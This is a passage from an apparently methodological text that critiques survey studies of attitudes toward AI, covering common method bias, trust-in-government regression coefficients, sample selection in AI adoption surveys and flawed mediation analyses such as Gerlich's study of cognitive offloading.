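| Support for bans | 3 | 0.79 | 0.64 | – |

The reliabilities are values of Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate. At 0.64, the three-question measure of trust in government is the weakest.

Bullock and colleagues also ran Harman's test on all the key variables. The first factor explained 37% of the variance, and they concluded that common method bias is "less of a concern", but noted that such tests are not definitive. The previous section's invented questionnaire, with four unrelated constructs, gave 36%, so 37% is weak evidence either way. In their limitations, they cite a 2015 paper by Favero and Bullock for the view that the only remedy is an independent source of data, which their analysis lacks.

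### Perceived risk and support for bans

The correlation between perceived risk and support for bans is 0.64. The marker-variable correction estimates how much of that correlation would remain after removing a given amount of shared method variance. If two unrelated questions in this survey would correlate at 0.1, the corrected correlation is (0.64 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.60. For a shared correlation of 0.2 it is 0.55, and for 0.3 it is 0.49. It would be zero only if the shared correlation were 0.64. The variance model, which also allows for noise, gives a true correlation of about 0.59 when a method effect common to every answer accounts for 24% of the variance.

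Because the data are public, researchers can estimate the shared correlation. The questionnaire's statements about the moral standing of animals and the environment might serve as markers, though not ideal ones, because moral concern for animals could be related to views on AI.

The survey's one pair of opposite statements gives some evidence about acquiescence. Respondents gave an average rating of 4.90 to "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 to the same statement with "I oppose". Consistent answers would add up to 8, but these averages add up to 8.30, so respondents leaned towards agreement by an average of about 0.15 points per question. A minority could still have agreed with everything.

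Comparing the two regulation scales is more informative. All three ban statements favour a ban, so a habit of agreeing (acquiescence) would raise scores on the whole scale, as it would on all four risk statements. The slowing scale includes a reversed statement, which cancels much of this effect. If acquiescence explained a large part of the link with perceived risk, the correlation should be clearly weaker for slowing than for bans, but it is 0.60 for slowing and 0.64 for bans. Acquiescence therefore probably adds little, although this comparison cannot detect bias from a respondent's general mood or wish to look consistent.

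It is harder to tell whether perceived risk and support for a ban are separate constructs. The standard correction for noise raises their correlation from 0.64 to 0.64 / √(0.88 × 0.79), or about 0.77. That is below 0.90, the level at which Bullock and colleagues consider two measures indistinguishable. But the two regulation scales, which are supposed to measure milder and stronger versions of the same attitude, also correlate at 0.64, or about 0.82 after correction. Perceived risk is thus almost as closely related to support for bans as support for slowing AI is.

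Other data suggest that worries about AI tend to go together. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, asked people about 16 concerns, such as job losses and plagiarism, and found one dominant factor that explained about half of the variance. That factor could reflect a real general worry or the shared survey method, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the AIMS risk and ban scales both measure such a worry, then the fact that one predicts the other shows little more than that people who are wary of AI are wary of it in several ways.

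The scales for perceived risk and support for bans overlap, but they seem to measure different things, a belief and a policy preference. A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 41% of the noise-free variation in support for bans unexplained by perceived risk. For example, someone can think AI is dangerous and still oppose a ban because other countries would carry on developing it.

Bullock and colleagues also used regressions to predict support for regulation from several measures at once. With the other predictors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans (standardised coefficients). Adding perceived risk to the model raised the explained share of variance in support for bans from 20% to 46%.

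None of this shows the direction of influence. Fear of AI may lead people to want a ban, but people who dislike technology companies, or who object to artificial minds on moral grounds, may want a ban first and accept claims about harm afterwards. The authors say they could not test causal relationships with these data, and they call for experiments.

An experiment on a related question supports the first direction. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, two read about other campaign uses of AI, and the fourth read nothing. Respondents then said whether they agreed with an immediate, temporary ban on building and using powerful AI. Among those who read about deception, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. With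 497 people in each of these two groups, the 95% interval for the 9-point difference runs from about 3 to 15 points.

Respondents also gave these answers in a single questionnaire, but the experiment randomly assigned what they read, so a general mood or a habit of agreeing could not have caused the difference. A second experiment with 4,451 people found a similar rise among Democrats, whichever party the text accused of deception.

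The experiments do not confirm the AIMS result. Jungherr and colleagues varied information about a specific harm. That information may have increased support for a halt as much by making respondents angry at politicians as by giving them a sense of danger. Some respondents may also have guessed what the researchers expected. The text was about election deception, whereas the AIMS scale covers personal harm, harm to the country and extinction.

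The 29% and 38% are also poor estimates of national opinion, because the respondents came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the AIMS questions from a Prolific sample and an Ipsos sample in late 2024 and found significant differences on 82% of the items. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample and 66% in the Ipsos sample. A comparison between randomly assigned groups is less vulnerable to this problem, though the effect of the text could still be larger or smaller in a more worried population.

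### How the sign for trust in government changes

Bullock and colleagues predicted that trust in government increases support for regulation, and they marked this hypothesis as supported for both slowing and bans. But all four correlations between trust in government and support for regulation in the table above are negative or close to zero. The slider, the only question that mentions trust in governments, has a correlation of −0.28 with support for slowing AI.

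The sign changes because people who trust governments on AI also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI itself (0.62), and people who trust companies and AI tend to oppose slowing AI down. A regression removes the part of trust in government that overlaps with the other two. When there are only two predictors, the coefficient for trust in government is

(correlation of government trust with slowing − correlation between the two trust measures × correlation of the other trust measure with slowing) / (1 − squared correlation between the two trust measures)

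With trust in companies as the other predictor, the coefficient is (−0.28 + 0.68 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.68²), which is zero to two decimal places. With trust in AI instead, it is +0.01, and with both trust measures included, it is +0.11.

Bullock and colleagues, who also controlled for age, income, politics and other characteristics, report a coefficient of 0.09. With the three-question measure, the published coefficients are 0.23 for trust in government, −0.27 for companies and −0.37 for AI, compared with 0.23, −0.29 and −0.36 from the correlations alone. The demographic controls make little difference here, so readers can use the correlations to explore other assumptions.

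People who trust governments more are on average less keen to slow AI down (−0.28), but among people with the same trust in companies and in AI, those who trust governments more are slightly keener (+0.11). The abstract's sentence that "Individuals with higher trust in government favor regulation" reads like a claim about people on average, but the evidence supports it only when trust in companies and in AI is held constant.

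An official might want to know whether winning the public's trust would increase support for AI rules. The second figure would be the better guide if a government could become more trusted without changing how people see AI companies. The first would be better if trust in government, companies and the rest of the AI enterprise rises and falls together. Neither figure shows that trust affects support.

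### Are the trust measures separate?

The second question makes sense only if trust in government is distinct from the other kinds of trust. Bullock and colleagues argue that it is, because their three-question measure of it correlates only 0.50 with trust in companies, far below 0.90. But measurement noise lowers this correlation, and the three-question measure has a reliability of only 0.64. Correcting for noise raises the correlation to about 0.72, and raises the one between trust in companies and trust in AI from 0.67 to about 0.81.

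The slider does worse, correlating more strongly with trust in companies (0.68) than with the three-question measure of trust in government (0.64), even though it is one of those three questions. The published means and standard deviations imply that it correlates at only about 0.32 with the other two government questions combined. Answers about trusting governments therefore resemble answers about trusting companies much more than answers about what governments are able to do.

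Part of the reason may be that the government and company sliders had the same introduction, "AI systems include many different parts", and the same response scale. The list also included training data and engineers, and a respondent moving down it could easily have put every slider in a similar place. The reliability of a single slider is unknown, but if it were 0.80, the correlation with trust in companies would be 0.87 after correction for noise. If it were 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.93, which is above the authors' limit.

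The other two trust measures leave 49% of the variance in the slider unexplained. If 30% of the slider's total variance is noise, then noise makes up roughly three fifths of the unexplained part. The regression uses only this part to estimate the coefficient for trust in government.

### What shared method would do to the coefficient

A shared method could affect the coefficient in two opposite ways. Acquiescence adds a positive amount to every correlation, so the marker correction subtracts that amount from all the pairs, both those between trust measures and those between trust and support for slowing AI. A general liking for AI, from mood or a first impression, raises answers about trust and lowers support for slowing. Correcting for it means subtracting the shared amount from the correlations between trust measures and adding it to the negative correlations between trust and support,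 then dividing by the same denominator as before.

| Assumption about shared method | Coefficient for the slider | Coefficient for the three-question measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Acquiescence, shared correlation 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Acquiescence, shared correlation 0.2 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| General liking, size 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| General liking, size 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

This is a sensitivity exercise, so no row estimates the true value. The published standard error for the slider's coefficient is about 0.04, so a coefficient of 0.03 would not be distinguishable from zero. A fairly small amount of acquiescence would remove the finding, and a somewhat larger amount would reverse it.

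The acquiescence rows probably overstate the effect of agreeing by habit, because they assume a shared correlation of 0.2 in every pair. The reversed statement in the slowing scale cancels much of that effect, and the sliders and yes-or-no questions don't ask for agreement in the way the other statements do.

Correcting for noise also strengthens the reported result. If the calculation accounts for the reliability of every scale and assumes no shared method effect, the coefficient for the three-question measure rises from 0.23 to about 0.61. A figure that large is hard to believe, because the correction raises the correlations between the trust measures to between 0.51 and 0.81, and when predictors overlap that much, small errors in the inputs produce large changes in the result. The same data can give a coefficient anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.6, depending on which source of error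 a reader takes most seriously.

The authors think people who trust government believe that its agencies can oversee AI effectively. They caution that their measure of trust may reflect belief in governments' ability to enforce AI rules more than general trust in government. They also say that a questionnaire about AI risks and safety may have steered respondents toward particular answers.

The results support this narrower reading better than the headline claim. The published figures imply a combined correlation of about +0.07 between the two questions about governments' power and support for slowing AI, compared with −0.28 for the slider. In a regression that also includes trust in companies and in AI, the two power questions have a coefficient of about 0.21, close to the published 0.23 for the full three-question measure. So the published coefficient comes mostly from people who think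 that governments can regulate AI. These people would plausibly be more willing to let governments do so, although people who want regulation may equally persuade themselves that it would work.

### Evidence from outside the AIMS questionnaire

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an older survey of 2,000 Americans, measured a similar kind of trust. People's trust in various bodies to develop and manage AI responsibly did not predict whether they supported developing it. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the older one predates ChatGPT and asked about support for developing AI rather than restricting it. Still, the difference makes it risky to treat either pattern as a stable fact about public opinion.

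No published experiment seems to have changed people's trust in government and then measured their support for AI regulation. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, randomly assigns participants to videos and measures support for AI regulation with an index. Its other main outcomes concern jobs, income and redistribution, and it does not list trust in government.

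Polls repeated over time offer a rough substitute, because confidence in government has recently fallen among US Democrats and risen among Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that in 2024, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, according to Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a summary of Pew's report. If trust in government raised support for regulation, Democrats should have become less supportive over these two years and Republicans more supportive.

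The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. It found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. About three quarters of Democrats doubted at the time that the government could regulate AI well, so people evidently do not need to trust the government to want rules.

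That is still compatible with a small effect. If confidence is roughly normally distributed, the change among Democrats from 54% to 74% doubtful is a shift of about half a standard deviation. With the published coefficients of 0.09 and 0.23, that shift would reduce support for regulation by 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, or about 2 to 5 percentage points. News about AI and a change of president could easily move opinion by more than that over the same two years. To detect an effect of this size, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or change their trust experimentally.

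## Questionnaires on AI adoption and on AI governance in organisations

Surveys about AI at work use similar methods to the AIMS survey, but researchers use them to draw conclusions about behaviour and business results as well as opinions. Most research on why employees take up AI relies on acceptance models, which explain people's use of a technology by their beliefs about it. The technology acceptance model (TAM), which Davis published in 1989, predicts that people will intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), from 2003, adds the views of colleagues and the support available. A 2012 extension, UTAUT2, adds enjoyment, price and habit. Studies of AI often include trust or perceived risk as well.

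Researchers usually write a few statements for each construct and ask people how much they agree with each one. They then estimate path coefficients, which have the same meaning as the standardised coefficients in the AIMS analysis.

### Two adoption studies

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adoption Intention*, surveyed 250 business professionals in Vietnam about reporting software with AI features, such as automatic insights and plain-language queries. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn and executive education networks in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. To qualify, respondents had to use dashboards or reports regularly in management decisions and have no role in building them. Neither screening question asked whether their software had AI features, so some may have rated features they had never used.

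Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, asked software developers at Italian firms with 10 to 250 employees whether they intended to keep using generative AI. They recruited through their own contacts, LinkedIn posts and University of Bari alumni. Of the 186 people who responded, they excluded seven who had never used such tools at work and 25 others, mostly non-programmers, which left 154.

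| Study | Supposed cause | Supposed effect | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Perceived usefulness | Intention to use | 0.39 |
| Pham and colleagues | Trust | Intention to use | 0.34 |
| Pham and colleagues | Intention to use | Perceived decision quality | 0.36 |
| Pham and colleagues | Trust | Perceived decision quality | 0.31 |
| Calefato and colleagues | Perceived usefulness | Intention to continue | 0.48 |
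| Calefato and colleagues | Enjoyment | Intention to continue | 0.24 |
| Calefato and colleagues | Ease of use | Intention to continue | 0.22 |
| Calefato and colleagues | Resources and support | Intention to continue | 0.04 |

Every coefficient except the last is statistically significant. The Italian model explains 65% of the variance in intention, which seems high for a model with four predictors.

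### When the cause restates the effect

Part of that 65% probably comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. One of the Italian usefulness statements is "I find GenAI tools useful in my daily work", and one of the intention statements is "I will always try to use GenAI tools in my daily work". Someone who agreed with the first would need a special reason to reject the second, such as an employer or client who forbids it. Few of these developers seem to have had such a reason, since about 94% of the 119 who gave valid answers about whether their use was voluntary agreed that it was entirely their own choice.

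Before fitting their model, Calefato and colleagues ran a factor analysis to see which questions belonged together. The usefulness, enjoyment and intention questions formed one factor, and the ease and support questions formed another. The researchers still treated all five as separate constructs, and the constructs passed the usual checks of discriminant validity. One check, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, estimates how strongly two constructs would correlate if they were measured without error. For usefulness and intention it was 0.81, just under the usual limit of 0.85, so the two constructs share about two thirds of their variance once measurement error is removed.

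Trust and intention overlap similarly in the Vietnamese study. Pham and colleagues measured trust as confidence in AI-generated insights and intention as willingness to rely on AI-enabled systems in future decisions. Being willing to rely on a system is close to what most people mean by trusting it. In Pyae's survey of Thai students, a comparison with random data supported only one factor among the six constructs, so the data could not show which of them mattered most for intention.

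Because of this overlap, a manager can't conclude from the coefficient of 0.48 that a better tool would increase use by a given amount. The same favourable opinion may have produced both answers. The coefficient does show that, as expected, few developers in the sample thought the tools useless but planned to keep using them.

Shared-method error is unlikely to explain these relationships entirely. If construct and method variance had their average shares and the method were fully shared, two unrelated constructs would have a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.37 (0.24 / 0.65). The ratio for trust and perceived decision quality in the Vietnamese study is 0.72, which would imply a true correlation of about 0.56. Pham and colleagues rely on Harman's test and report a first factor of 31.4%. Their reliabilities and ratios imply a first factor of at least 44%, so one of the published figures is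 probably wrong, although either first-factor figure would pass the test.

### Stated intentions, reported use and logged use

Neither model includes a record of anyone using AI. Calefato and colleagues justify this by citing earlier research in which intentions to continue using a system predicted later use. But Limayem, Hirt and Cheung argued in 2007 that intention predicts use less well once use becomes habitual, because people no longer decide each time.

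In an experiment on simple tasks reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of the tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% expected to use it, but between 21% and 54% did. These are group rates, so they don't show whether the people with the strongest intentions used AI most. If they did, intention could still correlate with use even though the predicted rate was too low.

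Many adoption surveys ask about past use instead of intentions, but memory is unreliable too. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons of self-reports with social media platforms' records. Ernala and colleagues (2020) found that Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated how often they visited it. Goetzen and colleagues (2023) found that TikTok users also tended to overestimate their time. The direction of the error can therefore depend on whether a question asks about minutes or visits.

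*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 people's descriptions of their chatbot use with 140,834 messages from their chat histories. The study focused on personal questions and on whether people asked the AI to decide or judge for them or to help them think. The researchers described eight roles an AI could play, such as decision-maker or sounding board, and asked participants which they used most. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers, so participants knew only a little about their own habits.

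Respondents tended to err in ways that flattered them. The role of decision-maker ranked third in the self-reports but first in the logs. The role in which the AI helps someone weigh up a judgement ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs. Restricting the logs to the previous six months, the period the questions covered, did not change this pattern.

A language model sorted the messages into roles, and participants may have understood the roles differently, so some of the apparent errors may come from the classification. When shown the results, 92% of participants agreed that these accurately reflected their use. This is reassuring, but it is also a self-report, and the participants had just said they were surprised.

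People who donate their chat histories may differ from those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared donors of ChatGPT logs with non-donors. The two groups reported using ChatGPT about equally often. Among donors, 63.8% had used it for more than a year, compared with 58.8% of non-donors, but the difference in length of use was not significant after correction for multiple tests. All of them were established ChatGPT users, so the comparison provides little information about light users.

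In a study of how variables relate, errors in reported AI use matter most when they depend on attitude. As an invented example, suppose that liking for AI correlates at 0.1 with actual use, and that reported use equals 0.7 × actual use + 0.4 × liking + random error, with all three variables standardised. Reported use then correlates with liking at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.4, or 0.47. If liking did not affect the reports, the correlation would be 0.07. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a questionnaire alone.

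One remedy is to link survey answers to usage logs for the same people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) matched users' answers to an 11-question survey with an automated analysis of their conversations, because answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. Logs can't replace the survey entirely, since they don't record whether someone trusts the tool or regrets using it.

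### Managers who rate both governance and results

In research on responsible AI (policies and controls meant to keep AI systems fair, safe and accountable), the respondent is usually a manager and the outcome is the firm's performance. For example, the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, and its *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* calls responsible AI "a performance lever". According to GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*, executives whose companies had oversight committees and real-time monitoring reported revenue growth 34% more often, and cost savings 65% more often, than executives at companies with weaker controls.

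The executives reported both the controls and the results, so a difference of this size can arise even if governance has no effect. Suppose half the executives describe their firms generously and say yes to any favourable question 75% of the time, while the other half are cautious and say yes 35% of the time. Then 62% of those who report an oversight committee will also report revenue growth, compared with 46% of those who report no committee. The first group is 35% more likely to report growth, which is almost exactly EY's figure.

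This doesn't prove that EY's result is spurious. Governance may help, for instance by preventing costly errors, and successful firms may also have more money to spend on committees. But EY advises companies to move "further along the responsible AI journey" to get more value from their investments, and that advice is sound only if governance does help.

EY's survey also asked executives to match controls to five AI risks, and only 12% matched all five correctly. The share was 11% among chief risk officers and 6% among chief executives. Executives who can't match controls to risks may not be good judges of whether their firm has the right controls. They could know whether revenue grew, but the survey asked about improvements from AI, which are much harder to judge because many other things affect revenue.

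The executives said their companies had put an average of seven of ten responsible AI measures in place. By contrast, the AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, reports that disclosure and governance maturity "remain uneven" and that many firms are experimenting faster than they are formalising oversight. The two projects cover different companies and use different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

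Academic studies of governance and performance use more careful models but often depend on similar data. Papagiannidis studied 144 Nordic firms in *From Responsible AI Governance to Competitive Performance* and concluded that responsible AI governance improves competitive performance indirectly, through better management of knowledge. Vann Yaroson, Abadie and Roux (2025) surveyed 301 UK supply chain managers in *Human-artificial intelligence collaboration in supply chain outcomes*. They found no significant direct relationship between human-AI collaboration and either of their outcomes, but reported an indirect one through responsible AI. Such indirect claims raise further problems, which are covered in the discussion of mediation models.

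The two outcomes in the British study are hard to verify from a firm's accounts. "Supply chain well-being" combines resilience, supplier relationships, employee satisfaction, sustainability and the ethical treatment of partners, while sustainable business performance has social, environmental and economic parts. Vann Yaroson and colleagues acknowledge that both may be hard to quantify. Their definition of responsible AI includes fairness, accountability and sustainability, so a manager who thinks the firm behaves ethically has grounds to give high ratings for both responsible AI and the outcomes. Profit margins, staff turnover or regulators' records would not overlap with the supposed cause in this way.

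Recruitment can add to the problem. Three organisations that work on privacy and information policy helped distribute the survey for the *Responsible AI Management Report*, a study by Ohio State University's Program on Data and Governance. Its respondents are therefore likely to include many people whose job is to run such programmes. Ohio State University's *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* presents the results as evidence that responsible AI is a source of value and competitiveness, but notes that the firms were mostly very large.

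### Recruiting only people who use AI

Most of the adoption studies above use purposive samples or convenience samples (whoever is easiest to reach). Dropping non-users skews the averages and can also change the relationships between answers, even if every answer is accurate.

A hypothetical company has 400 employees. Half think AI is useful, and half have a helpdesk and training from their employer. The two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. Both the belief and the support make employees more likely to start using AI, but among those who start, only the belief affects whether they intend to continue.

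| Employees | Number | Users of AI | Users who intend to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, with support | 100 | 80 | 72 |
| Useful, no support | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| Not useful, with support | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Not useful, no support | 100 | 10 | 5 |

A researcher who surveys all 400 people will find that 70% of those with support use AI, twice the rate among those without it (35%). A researcher who surveys only the 210 users can't find this difference, because everyone in the sample has already adopted AI.

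The survey of users will also show a correlation that doesn't exist across the company. Among users, perceived usefulness and support correlate at −0.29, because almost nobody without support started using AI unless they thought it useful. As a result, 73% of users with support intend to continue, compared with 84% of users without it, so support looks harmful. A researcher who controls for usefulness will see the apparent effect of support disappear, and may conclude that companies don't need to provide training.

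Something like this could have happened in the Italian study, in which resources and support had a coefficient of 0.04. The study could not show whether support had helped people start using AI tools, and few respondents had come close to giving them up, as only 12 of the 154 used them monthly or less. If poor support had already driven people away from the tools, most of them would be missing from the sample.

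Narrow samples can also weaken real correlations. If the spread of a predictor in the sample is a fraction u of its spread in the population, and the relationship is a straight line, then

sample correlation = u × R / √(1 − R² + u² × R²)

where R is the correlation in the population. The Italian researchers had first run a pilot survey of 17 developers at one company, where usefulness and intention correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.74 in the main survey. Usefulness scores had a standard deviation of 0.45 in the pilot and 0.68 in the main survey, so u is about 0.66 and the formula predicts a pilot correlation of about 0.59. The narrower range therefore explains part of the gap. Chance could easily explain the rest, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.30 among 17 people runs from about −0.21 to 0.68.

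In the main survey, no respondent averaged below 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale, on usefulness, ease, support or intention. The high correlations therefore come largely from differences between people who agree and people who agree strongly. If half of a sample marked 4 for everything and the other half marked 5, every pair of scales would correlate perfectly, and respondents would differ only in how readily they choose the end of a scale.

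Sample selection can also favour one product over another. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university, some of them recruited on the start page of the university's own chatbot. The main comparison covers the 116 who regularly used both that chatbot and ChatGPT. They trusted the university's version more and noticed fewer made-up facts in its answers, although both ran on GPT-4o by default. The researchers suggest that the university's logo may have inspired confidence. But people who are happy with ChatGPT have little reason to use a second chatbot, so those who use both may already have had doubts about ChatGPT.

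### What such samples can still test

Using a purposive sample can be reasonable. If a theory predicts that usefulness increases employees' intention to use AI, any group of employees can test it, and a group in which the prediction fails is evidence against it. Some theories concern only certain people. Pham and colleagues had good reason to exclude data analysts, because they argue that people who can't check an AI's reasoning have to rely on trust. Surveying current users is also a sensible way to study why people keep using AI, provided that people who quit are surveyed too.

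The design of the comparison can make up for some weaknesses of the sample. In the German study each person rated both chatbots, so a cheerful mood or a tendency to agree would raise both ratings and largely cancel out in the difference. That makes the higher trust in the university's chatbot more credible as a finding about those 116 people, though it may not hold for others at the university.

Null results can be informative because shared-method error often makes favourable answers correlate. In the British survey, for example, human-AI collaboration had no direct relationship with supply chain outcomes. If managers had simply rated everything about their firms highly, that relationship should have been positive, so general optimism probably didn't dominate their answers. A null coefficient can still be misleading when predictors overlap, because the estimate for one predictor may include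 an effect that belongs to both.

That is a problem for the Italian result on support. Support correlated at 0.59 with the intention to continue, but its coefficient in the model was only 0.04 because support also correlated at 0.73 with ease of use. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.12 to 0.21, so support could still have a modest role, nearly as large as the 0.22 estimated for ease of use, but not a dominant one.

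It is also unclear what the support measure captures. Calefato and colleagues dropped its only question about getting help from other people because it fitted poorly with the rest. The remaining three asked whether respondents had the necessary resources and knowledge and whether the tools were compatible with others they used. A developer could agree with all three without any help from an employer. The researchers also removed the questions about social influence, which did not form a coherent scale, so their model never tested that construct. The abstract's conclusion that social and organisational factors "played no significant role" therefore goes further than the data support.

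A null result is even weaker evidence when the scale is unreliable. Hannig and colleagues found no significant difference in how cautiously people checked the two chatbots' answers. But the reliability of their caution scale was low, and removing questions could not raise it above 0.41, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in behaviour.

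## Mediation models fitted to one-time questionnaires

In the British supply chain survey, Vann Yaroson and colleagues reported that human-AI collaboration improves results through responsible AI. This is a claim of mediation, in which X affects Y through a third variable M, the mediator. When X, M and Y all come from one questionnaire, the usual tests often support mediation even if none of the three affects the others.

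### How researchers calculate an indirect effect

Researchers fit two regressions, here with all variables standardised:

M = a × X + error

Y = c′ × X + b × M + error

The coefficient a measures how M varies with X, and b measures how Y varies with M among people with the same X. The direct effect, c′, is the part of the link between X and Y that doesn't run through M. The indirect effect is a × b, and adding it to c′ gives the total effect of X on Y. Researchers call the mediation partial if the indirect and direct effects are both significant, and full if only the indirect effect is.

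The traditional significance test, named after Michael Sobel, divides a × b by its approximate standard error:

SE of a × b = √(a² × SE_b² + b² × SE_a²)

Most researchers now use bootstrapping instead. Software draws thousands of new samples from the data, calculates a × b in each one, and checks whether the middle 95% of the results exclude zero. Both methods account only for sampling error, so they test whether a × b differs from zero in the population, but not whether X changes M or M changes Y.

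### What a causal reading requires

For a × b to be a causal effect, X must come before M and M before Y. Nothing outside the model can influence more than one of the three variables, and their measurements must not share errors. A one-time questionnaire provides no evidence about whether these conditions hold.

A mediation model fitted to a one-time questionnaire can't show which of its three variables is the mediator. Three variables have three correlations, and the model has three coefficients (a, b and c′), so it always reproduces the correlations exactly. All six possible orders of the variables therefore fit the data perfectly, and a good fit is no reason to prefer one of them.

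Even when the causal order is known, data from a single occasion can give badly wrong estimates of a process that takes time. Maxwell and Cole (2007) showed this in *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation*, including for cases where mediation is complete. In an invented example, each month's X is 0.9 times the previous month's X plus noise. M depends on the previous month's X (coefficient 0.3) and M (0.4), and Y depends on the previous month's M and Y with the same coefficients. Although X affects Y only through M, a survey in any one month would find an indirect effect of 0.07 and a direct effect of 0.11, so most of the effect would seem to bypass the mediator.

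Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, argued that even an experiment doesn't solve the problem if it randomises only X. Random assignment makes the estimated effect of X on M (*a*) trustworthy, but people still choose their own level of M, and whatever leads them to choose it may also affect Y. To assess this problem, Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, calculate how strongly an unmeasured influence would have to make the errors in the regressions for M and Y correlate for the true indirect effect to be zero. In *That's a Lot to Process!* (2022), Rohrer and colleagues complain that researchers often fit mediation models without stating the causal assumptions, which makes the models hard for readers to judge.

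### Mediation among unrelated constructs

Suppose 400 people answer one question about each of three unrelated constructs. As in the earlier variance model, 24% of the variance in every answer comes from a method effect that all the answers share. Each pair of answers then correlates at 0.24, and the mediation analysis goes as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | Correlation of X and M | 0.24 |
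| b | (0.24 − 0.24 × 0.24) / (1 − 0.24²) | 0.194 |
| Direct effect c′ | Same as b, because the correlations are equal | 0.194 |
| Indirect effect | 0.24 × 0.194 | 0.046 |
| Variance in Y explained | 0.194 × 0.24 + 0.194 × 0.24 | 0.093 |
| SE of a | √((1 − 0.24²) / 398) | 0.049 |
| SE of b | √((1 − 0.093) / ((1 − 0.24²) × 397)) | 0.049 |
| SE of indirect effect | √(0.24² × 0.049² + 0.194² × 0.049²) | 0.015 |
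| z | 0.046 / 0.015 | 3.1 |

A z of 3.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The direct effect is also significant, at 3.9 standard errors from zero, so the researcher reports partial mediation, with 19% of the total effect passing through M. We would expect a significant indirect effect in any sample larger than about 165.

Multi-question scales make this worse. With four questions per construct, the indirect effect rises to 0.08 and z to 4.1. With single questions whose method parts correlate at only 0.5, the questions correlate at 0.12 and the indirect effect falls to 0.013, which isn't significant (z = 1.6).

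Full mediation can arise in the same way. In another invented case, 301 managers have a general opinion of their firm, and nothing else connects their answers. This opinion correlates at 0.4 with their answers about X, 0.95 with those about M and 0.5 with those about Y. The indirect effect is then 0.18, and the direct effect is 0.02 and far from significant. M looks like the mechanism because it is the best measure of the managers' general opinion. The British result could have this explanation if the questions about responsible AI partly measured what managers thought of their firms as a whole. The lack of a direct link in that study is therefore weaker evidence against general optimism than it first appears.

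### AI use, cognitive offloading and critical thinking

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) makes a widely cited mediation claim that using AI tools weakens critical thinking through cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to an outside aid. The data come from 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media. Of these, 48% had doctorates, 22% were in top management, and only 110 were aged 17 to 25, the group Gerlich describes as most dependent on AI. Gerlich justifies the sample size with a margin-of-error formula, but that formula assumes random selection.

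Gerlich reports a total effect of AI use on critical thinking of −0.42, made up of an indirect effect of −0.25 and a direct effect of −0.17. Gerlich also reports measuring critical thinking with the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test in which people work through real-world scenarios. The questionnaire has no such tasks. Its eight critical thinking questions ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news.

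Four of the eight critical thinking questions are about AI. For instance, respondents rate whether they question the motives behind information from AI tools, or the assumptions underlying it. People who distrust AI will score highly on these questions and will probably use AI less, so some negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking scores is built into the scale. One of the questions on AI use, about cross-checking AI's information with other sources, also nearly repeats a critical thinking question.

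The five offloading questions cover things like search engines, phone reminders and whether technology has made finding information faster, but none mentions AI. Yet in one of Gerlich's tables, offloading correlates with AI use at 0.89. If both scales had a reliability of 0.90, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.99, which is too high to treat offloading as a separate mediator.

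Another table in the same paper gives different correlations for the same three variables. Each set of correlations implies its own mediation result.

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |
| Implied indirect effect | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Share of total effect that is indirect | 38% | 57% |
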